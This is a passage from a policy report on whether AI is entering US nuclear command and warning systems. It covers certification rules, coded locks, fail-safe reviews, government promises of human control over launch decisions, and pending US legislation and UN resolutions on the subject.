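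The rules have exceptions. A program office can ask for a deviation, and software that plans aircraft missions needs no nuclear safety certification. The Air Force reasons that the operator shows human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. An AI program could apparently pick the target without breaking the rule, as long as a person typed it in.

The rules are also changing. In 2022 the Air Force added a section on when developers may use continuous delivery, which means releasing software in frequent small updates. In June 2025 it was rewriting the whole manual and expected to publish the new version later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). Whether the new version keeps the requirement for readable code is a better indicator of the Air Force's intentions than speeches about AI.

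### Locks that add delay on purpose

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, slow even authorized launches. The crew has the weapon but a higher command holds the code, so the crew must wait for the code, check it and enter it correctly before they can arm the weapon.

The code lock makes it very unlikely that a thief or a rogue crew could use the weapon. If the code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But the lock also weakens positive control, because a crew cut off from its commanders can't use the weapon either.

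Delaying the final step can sometimes make it safer to start quickly. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes the Air Force's 1958 description of its "Fail Safe" plan, under which bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. Because the bombers would turn back if they heard nothing, commanders could react early to a doubtful report. The same principle could work for AI. A program that prompts officers to take a reversible step, such as calling the president's advisers, needs much less proof than one that prompts an irreversible step.

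### When readiness has beaten caution

The history is less reassuring than the rules. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave senior commanders the authority that Blair described to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders. He feared that a loss of communications would leave nobody able to give the order, and that was enough to make him share a power that had been his alone. But he shared it only with people, and only for a situation in which he could not act himself.

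Commanders resisted coded locks because they feared that the weapons would be unusable if the code did not arrive. In 1962 President Kennedy nevertheless ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where some were kept close to allied troops. Public evidence suggests that the Navy did not finish fitting coded controls to its missile submarines until 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

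Schedules mattered as well. In July 1961 the defense secretary sent the Air Force a memorandum on the "flexibility and safety" of the new Minuteman missile, which led to changes in the program. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016), a partly declassified file on that review, lists messages from Strategic Air Command about the effect on the program and its schedule. The subject lines suggest that the command was considering how much delay the changes would cause, though they do not prove that it objected.

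The best-known and most disputed case comes from Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, who wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officials could truthfully say the missiles had locks, but the locks did not restrain the crews, who all knew the code. A rule requiring human review of an AI program's advice could become meaningless in the same way if reviewers approve everything.

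In these cases, readiness tended to take priority over caution when officers feared that an order would not get through, and when the people who ran a safeguard were also responsible for launching on time. Caution took priority when a president feared losing control of the weapons, as in Europe, or when the danger receded. The 1992 report said the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and the submarines got their locks a few years later. This suggests that militaries find it easier to add safeguards when competition eases. Competition has since returned, but nothing public suggests the Navy has removed the locks, so an existing safeguard may be easier to keep than a new one is to add.

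### Which reasons survive competition

| Reason for caution | What could weaken it | Does it keep out AI that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a launch | Fear of losing the forces before they can fire | No, since a person still gives the order |
| Leaders guard the decision | Fear of being killed or cut off | No |
| Officers fear blame | Superiors who punish delay more than error | Partly |
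| Certification | A waiver or a rewritten manual | Only where the rules cover the software |
| Slow procurement | Money and urgent orders | For a while |

A mistaken launch would be no less terrible if a rival had faster weapons, so the first two reasons in the table should remain strong for a state with submarines at sea. They are weaker for a state that fears losing its leader and its whole arsenal in one attack.

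Officers' caution depends on what their superiors reward. An officer who takes Hegseth's January memo seriously will worry less about a program's errors and more about being the one who delayed it. The memo has so far had little visible effect on certification. The Air Force revised its certification instruction two months later, in March 2026, but according to its summary, the changes were mainly updated links and references and a new tool for tracking submissions.

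Slow procurement is the weakest protection, because money and political attention can overcome it without anyone deciding that the risk has become acceptable.

### Chosen slowness and accidental slowness

Participants in the 2025 workshop who had government experience said AI has been slow to arrive in NC3 because people are unwilling to take risks with it and because much of the equipment is too old. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, and where the equipment cannot run AI, the absence of AI is not evidence of restraint.

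One sign that a delay is deliberate is a written rule that gives a reason for it, such as the requirement for two human actions before a launch. New hardware does not remove that kind of delay. The other sign is a refusal to speed up when doing so would be easy. The Air Force gave SACCS modern storage in 2019 but left it without an internet address, which looks like a choice, or at least the habit of people who knew why keeping it offline mattered.

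Sentinel's delays fail both tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs for U.S. Nuclear Weapon Programs Continue to Spiral Out of Control* attributes the program's troubles partly to officials skipping normal reviews and rushing into a contract with a single bidder. Skipping those deliberate checks may have caused some of the accidental delay.

It is not yet clear how much of the absence of AI from nuclear warning is due to deliberate restraint and how much to old equipment. This will become clearer as new satellites, ground systems and launch centres replace that equipment.

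### Fail-safe reviews

An independent review could answer some of these questions, because its members can see classified systems. A fail-safe review examines a country's nuclear weapons and command system for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority.

The United States completed its first nuclear failsafe review in 1992, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that her commission approved more than 50 steps. Large parts of the commission's report are still classified, and the locks on submarines are the clearest result that outsiders can confirm. The commission also studied devices that would let the United States destroy its own missiles after a mistaken launch, but very little is public about whether the Pentagon acted on the idea.

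Congress ordered a second review, on the same model, in the defence law for fiscal 2022. The reviewers finished shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025. Writing for the European Leadership Network that October, Berghofer noted that the new administration had said nothing publicly about the review, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that the review was "briefed to Congress". The group is probably the more reliable source on this point because it helped persuade Congress to order the review. Neither source gives any findings, and outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI.

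No other nuclear state is known to have carried out a comprehensive review of this kind. Berghofer thinks France is the most open about its safeguards. French law separates the people responsible for keeping the weapons secure from those who would carry out an order, and officials report to parliament on the arrangement. In Britain she found only one recent mention of the subject in Parliament, when Lord Browne asked whether the government planned a review like the American one.

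In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that cover AI. She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that testing can adequately validate new technology. AI puts all three in doubt. A government can conduct such a review of its own forces without a treaty or a rival's cooperation.

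The main weakness of the idea is timing. The two American reviews were three decades apart, and companies replace their AI models several times a year. A review of a particular model would be out of date by the time officials had read it. Reviewers could more usefully map where AI output enters nuclear planning and warning, and recommend which entry points to close, because the entry points change much more slowly than the models. They could also find out whether STRATCOM's planners use Maven.

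### Proposals for an AI risk framework

Several groups have proposed rules for deciding which uses of AI to allow. After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists recommended setting explicit guidelines and metrics and keeping the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority, off limits to AI. It also recommended that officials compare each AI proposal with alternatives that might achieve the same goal with less risk, including changes in doctrine. For example, if the aim is to give a president more time, planning to ride out an attack would give far more time than any software. The federation held another expert meeting in February 2026 and published its recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

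The most detailed plan is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework together. They would measure how often a program invents false information when given data like what it would handle in service. They would also test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which the experiments on aircraft recognition did not do. Specialists would attack the program to see how it and its operators responded.

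STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply the framework. They know the most about the missions and the technology, but STRATCOM wants the tools and the AI office exists partly to spread them. The Air Force's software manual avoids this conflict of interest by requiring independent testers for its most demanding reviews, and an AI framework should do the same.

None of these proposals is binding. The 2025 workshop report found no known American guidance or metrics for judging AI in NC3, and six months later the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that no existing framework credibly covers certifying AI in any military system. Classified guidance may exist, but people who work closely with the Pentagon on this subject don't seem to know of it.

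The certification rules are binding and would probably keep a neural network off the path that carries a launch order. But they were written for ordinary code, and officials can't use them to tell a fairly safe network from a dangerous one. If someone waived the requirement for readable code, officials would have no other standard to apply. An AI tool outside the certification rules faces only the Pentagon's ordinary testing requirements, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any that are not set by law.

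## Promises and laws on human control of nuclear launch

Officials can rewrite or waive many of the certification rules that keep AI away from nuclear launches. Laws are harder to set aside, and breaking a public promise to other governments is at least embarrassing. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The wording varies widely, and some of the promises would allow software to do nearly everything except make the final choice.

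### What governments have promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects most of the promises governments have made since.

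| Date | Who | Key words | What they cover | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain, in its defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons | None, national policy |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a joint paper | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning, planning, advice and the order | None, political promise |
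| October 2022 | United States, in the Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same, for starting and for ending nuclear use | None, national policy |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | None, statement after a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
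| November 2025 | China, in a white paper | People take "the ultimate responsibility", with weapons "under human control" | Responsibility and the weapons | None, national policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | AI in nuclear command "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use | Command systems that include AI | None, recommendation |
| February 2026 | India, in a statement in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including alerts and targeting | None, political promise |
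| May 2026 | United States, in its report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference | A human in the loop "in all cases", both in advising the president and in carrying out his orders | Advice and the order | None, national policy |
| May 2026 | Russia, in its NPT report | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" | None, national policy |
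| 2026 | France, in its NPT report | Refers back to the August 2022 promise | As in August 2022 | None, political promise |

The Arms Control Association lists no promise from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike, which is evidence against a commitment to human control. Pakistan told the UN that it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged other nuclear states to endorse the principle. This is a little weaker than promising to follow it.

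Several of these promises are looser than they appear. Britain's applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use. China's depends on responsibility, and a person can be responsible for a machine that acts alone. According to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Russia calls its approach an "immutable constant". But Perimeter, as Blair described it, would arguably have met the Russian standard, because a small crew carried out the last steps.

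### What the different words permit

In a hypothetical attack, satellites report 60 missiles heading for the American silos. A program classifies the attack as real and alerts the president without an officer assessing the reports first. The program also chooses the targets in the three options on his screen. He picks an option and proves his identity with his code, and the crews turn their keys.

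This is consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would break the 2022 American, British and French promise twice, since judging the attack and choosing the targets are both critical to informing that decision. To keep the promise, an officer would have to assess the warning and a planner would have to settle the options.

Even the 2022 wording leaves two gaps. A government could say that a program choosing which five of 40 reports appear on the president's screen is only sorting them, and that sorting is not a "critical" action. It could also count an officer who presses "accept" on every assessment as "involved". A strict reader would reply that the three governments promised control as well as involvement, and that this officer is not in control. Nobody has defined how much an officer must check to be in control.

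*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found broad agreement on keeping human control over nuclear decisions but no clear list of the actions it covers. One government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. According to Su and colleagues, "nuclear command, control and communications" in China refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American term also includes situational awareness and planning. Two governments could therefore sign the same statement about nuclear command and disagree about whether it covers a warning radar.

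The American promise changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration dropped those words and added "in all cases". The new wording could be stricter, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation, and the administration probably meant it as one.

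Admiral Correll did not mention AI in his answers on nuclear command in 2025, but in March 2026 he told a House committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret large streams of data, as Kimball reports. He did not say that any of this data feeds nuclear warning or planning. If it does, the American promise would still allow this use of AI as long as people stayed in the loop.

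### American law

Section 1638 of the defence law for fiscal 2025 is the only American statute in force on the subject. It declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out the president's orders. It does not cover how the president reaches a decision, so an AI program could supply all of his advice without conflicting with the section. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, but this one imposes no requirements on anyone.

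Some members of Congress wanted a firmer rule. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, proposed a bill to prohibit AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, but Congress did not pass it. The Senate Armed Services Committee returned to the issue in its draft of the defence law for fiscal 2027, which it approved on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon."

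The ban covers only the decision, not anything that leads up to it. Eight days earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which would also prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. The next table applies these texts to four things a program might do. Some entries are a matter of interpretation, since no court or agency has ruled on any of them.

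| What the program does | Biden–Xi statement | August 2022 paper | Section 1638 | Senate committee's draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone whether an attack is real | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed with a senior official's approval |
| Chooses the targets in the president's options | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Fires the missiles on the president's order, with no crew | Allowed | Barred | Against policy | Probably allowed | Barred |
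| Decides to launch and does so | Barred | Barred | Against policy | Barred | Barred |

The committee's ban would therefore stop a machine like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, but STRATCOM's planners could still use something like Maven to rank nuclear targets. The committee may have wanted that result, since its draft largely supports military AI. The text on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section heading about AI agents "at scale and speed".

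A ban on AI in targeting would be harder to write. Gillibrand's bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. Older planning software that recommends a warhead for each silo might fit that definition. Congress would have to decide whether to outlaw tools that planners have used for years or limit the ban to software that learns from examples. The bill also contradicts itself by listing AI that selects nuclear targets among the uses a senior official may approve, although another section prohibits it.

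The approval process in Gillibrand's bill could matter as much as its bans. An official at under secretary level or higher would have to confirm in writing that a high-consequence AI system had passed realistic tests. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress at least 15 days before first using that type of system or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. It would also have to name an accountable person with the "practical ability" to pause or override the system. A tired officer with 30 seconds to respond might have the authority to override it but lack the practical ability.

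The committee's draft contains some of the same ideas. It would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of AI failures and near misses, which Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) calls an "incident reporting repository". If reviewers could see that record, they would have data on how often people catch a program's errors, which nuclear command mostly lacks. Another section is titled "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If it means what the title suggests, it could help with Shanahan's worry about AI text that reaches nuclear planners with no record of its origin.

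The draft depends on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that AI systems work under realistic conditions. This could give the office a large new duty, but Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

### The stalled defence bill for 2027

The ban is not law, and progress has been slow. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, and Republican leaders planned to merge it with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The defence bill usually has support from both parties.

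Senate leaders tried on 14 July to open debate on the committee's bill, but they won the vote only 50 to 46 and needed 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. They withdrew the motion on 23 July, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's version. A November summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee also cited that version. As of early December, there was no reliable report of a final text.

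Congress has passed a defence authorization every year for more than six decades, often in December, so a final law is still likely. Whether it will contain the ban is less certain. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons and military AI, and Liang describes it as less specific and more deferential. In an early text from the House Armed Services Committee, that requirement comes right after a section on deploying AI models rapidly. But the ban is easy for negotiators to accept because it would change almost nothing for the Pentagon, where no one has publicly proposed letting AI decide on a launch. A ban on AI in targeting, by contrast, would affect work that STRATCOM wants to do.

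### The United Nations and the summits

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. In the passage Kimball quotes, the resolution urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of any command system that includes AI. Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

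The resolution asks for more than most governments have offered. By then all five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes had affirmed some version of human control, but none had published how it works in practice. The requirement that a system "will not autonomously initiate decisions" arguably also bars it from starting the process that leads to a launch, even if a person finishes it. On that reading, a program that calls the president without being told to would break the rule, although it would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. The NPT uses "nuclear-weapon State" only for the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea might say that the resolution does not address them.

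There has been little follow-up. Another resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in 2026 on military AI in general, but Kimball calls them inconclusive. That year's NPT conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. As of July, the Arms Control Association had found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting human control into practice.

Russia has objected to terms that such talks would need. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it accepted human control over weapons with AI as an important limit but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but governments usually define such terms through negotiation, and Russia's own phrase "decisive role" is no clearer.

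Governments have also discussed the subject at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and repeated the broad wording of the 2022 American, British and French paper. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. By 2026, Kimball writes, the summits lacked American, Russian and Chinese support. He adds that their agenda, which runs from autonomous weapons to innovation, is too wide for them to do much about nuclear command.

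The United States meanwhile promoted its own voluntary declaration on military AI. The first draft, in 2023, included the broad nuclear wording, but the published version left it out. Kimball does not explain why. The omission is some evidence that governments think such wording has consequences, since they would otherwise have had little reason to remove it.

### Whether unverifiable promises are worth having

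Outsiders cannot readily check these promises. Satellites can count missile silos and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but whether a program waits for a person's approval may depend on one setting. An inspector who watched an officer approve a launch in an exercise could not tell whether the same software had an automatic mode. In 1984 American intelligence tracked a test of Perimeter and noticed nothing unusual.

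A rival therefore learns very little from a signature. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a government is secretly automating its launches. If such a government would sign a pledge 90% of the time to avoid suspicion, and an honest one 95% of the time, a signature lowers the rival's estimate only to about 9.5%. A refusal raises it to about 18%. A state would be unwise to rely on the other side's promise when planning its own forces.

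Saltini and Pan argue that promising to keep a human in the loop can do harm, because a government may then feel that it has dealt with the problem, although over-trust and hidden errors can still cause an accident. This is a good reason to do more than promise. It is a weaker argument against promising at all, since there is little sign that governments would otherwise have studied automation bias more closely.

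The promises are more useful against automated threats. To frighten a rival with an automatic launch system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe, a leader has to announce it, and the announcement would openly break the promise. A leader could break the promise unnoticed by automating in secret, but a secret system cannot deter or coerce anyone. The penalty for an open breach would still be only diplomatic, and a leader desperate enough to make such a threat might not care. But allies and neutral countries could at least point to the leader's own words.

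Most of these governments also lose almost nothing by keeping their promises. A state with submarines at sea has little to gain from an automatic launch, so its promise matches its interests and is likely to last. The promises are therefore most reliable from the states least tempted to automate. North Korea, which probably has the strongest motive to automate, has made no such promise.

A promise may matter most inside the government that made it. Suppose a contractor offers STRATCOM a program that sends its assessment of an attack straight to the president's conference, saving the two minutes a warning crew would take. An officer who dislikes the idea can object that the United States has told the other members of the NPT that it will keep a human in the loop for informing the president. A superior then has to answer a question of policy rather than a personal worry. The Biden–Xi statement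 alone would not support this objection, because the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The public does not know how often officials use such arguments, and policies can change quickly. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American promise in its NPT report. A month later the president rescinded the Biden guidance that had made the same principle binding on agencies. Unless a classified annex replaced that guidance, the promise to other countries now has less domestic policy behind it than it had in May. On this evidence, Kimball is right to conclude that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate".

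A law that barred AI from nuclear targeting would give the officer a stronger basis for refusing an order to use it, because the order would be unlawful and neither the defense secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive the ban. Congress could still miss a violation inside a classified program, because its members learn about most such programs from the Pentagon. The notification rule in Gillibrand's bill would reduce that risk, but it depends on the Pentagon categorizing its own software correctly.

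### Proposals to make the promises operational

In November 2026 Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued for agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards. Kimball had made some specific proposals at a conference in Italy in July:

- Algorithms that help with early warning should have no physical connection to launch systems.
- AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans, or choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun.
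- Nuclear-armed states should report regularly to a standing group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command and on the safeguards they have added.
- They should move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Physical separation is the easiest rule for a government to adopt. In the United States, people already stand between the warning system and the launch crews, so the rule would mainly prevent a future connection. Foreign inspectors probably couldn't confirm the separation, but a country's own fail-safe reviewers could, because it is much easier to check that no link exists than to check how a neural network behaves. The rule would do nothing about a false warning that reaches the president through people, which is more likely to cause a mistaken launch.

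The ban on AI in targeting would restrict much more and meet more resistance. General Cotton wanted new options for the president in minutes instead of hours, and software is the obvious way to get them. Kimball responds that speed at this point endangers human oversight of the plans as well as the decision. A compromise might let planners use AI in peacetime, when they have months to check its work, but not during an attack, when nobody has time to find an outdated population record.

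Reporting to an expert group would take little effort and reveal few secrets. A government could state, for example, whether any machine-learning program filters the data behind an attack warning, and whether a second sensor operates independently of that program. Other states could not verify the answer, but the government's own officials would have to learn it before giving it. Vague replies would also be easier to spot beside more specific ones.

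Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by telling each other which features of AI systems they find destabilizing, and set modest goals they can reach soon. Each side may talk more freely about what it fears in the other's forces than about its own forces. These talks could also cover AI in conventional weapons. None of the nuclear promises would stop an AI-guided drone from attacking a nuclear command post, and Su and colleagues list such weapons as one of the three main ways AI could upset nuclear stability.

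Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to build on the Biden–Xi statement by agreeing that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, whether or not a human is in the loop. They would then express this goal as a numerical limit on accidental launches. They compare it to a skydiving rule that parachutes must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the choice of equipment to the skydiver. Such a goal would cover the warning and planning that the Biden–Xi statement leaves out, and would not go out of date when the software changed.

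However, it would be at least as hard to verify. A regulator can watch a parachute open, but a rival could see only another government's own estimate of its accident risk, which would rest on secret data and guesses about how officers behave. Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk, or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

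Kimball's most ambitious proposal is to give up prompt retaliation. It has the least to do with software, because it would remove the president's deadline. A promise to do this would be hard to verify, but retiring the silo missiles, as Blair wanted, would be visible from space. The proposal faces the same opposition that Blair's did.
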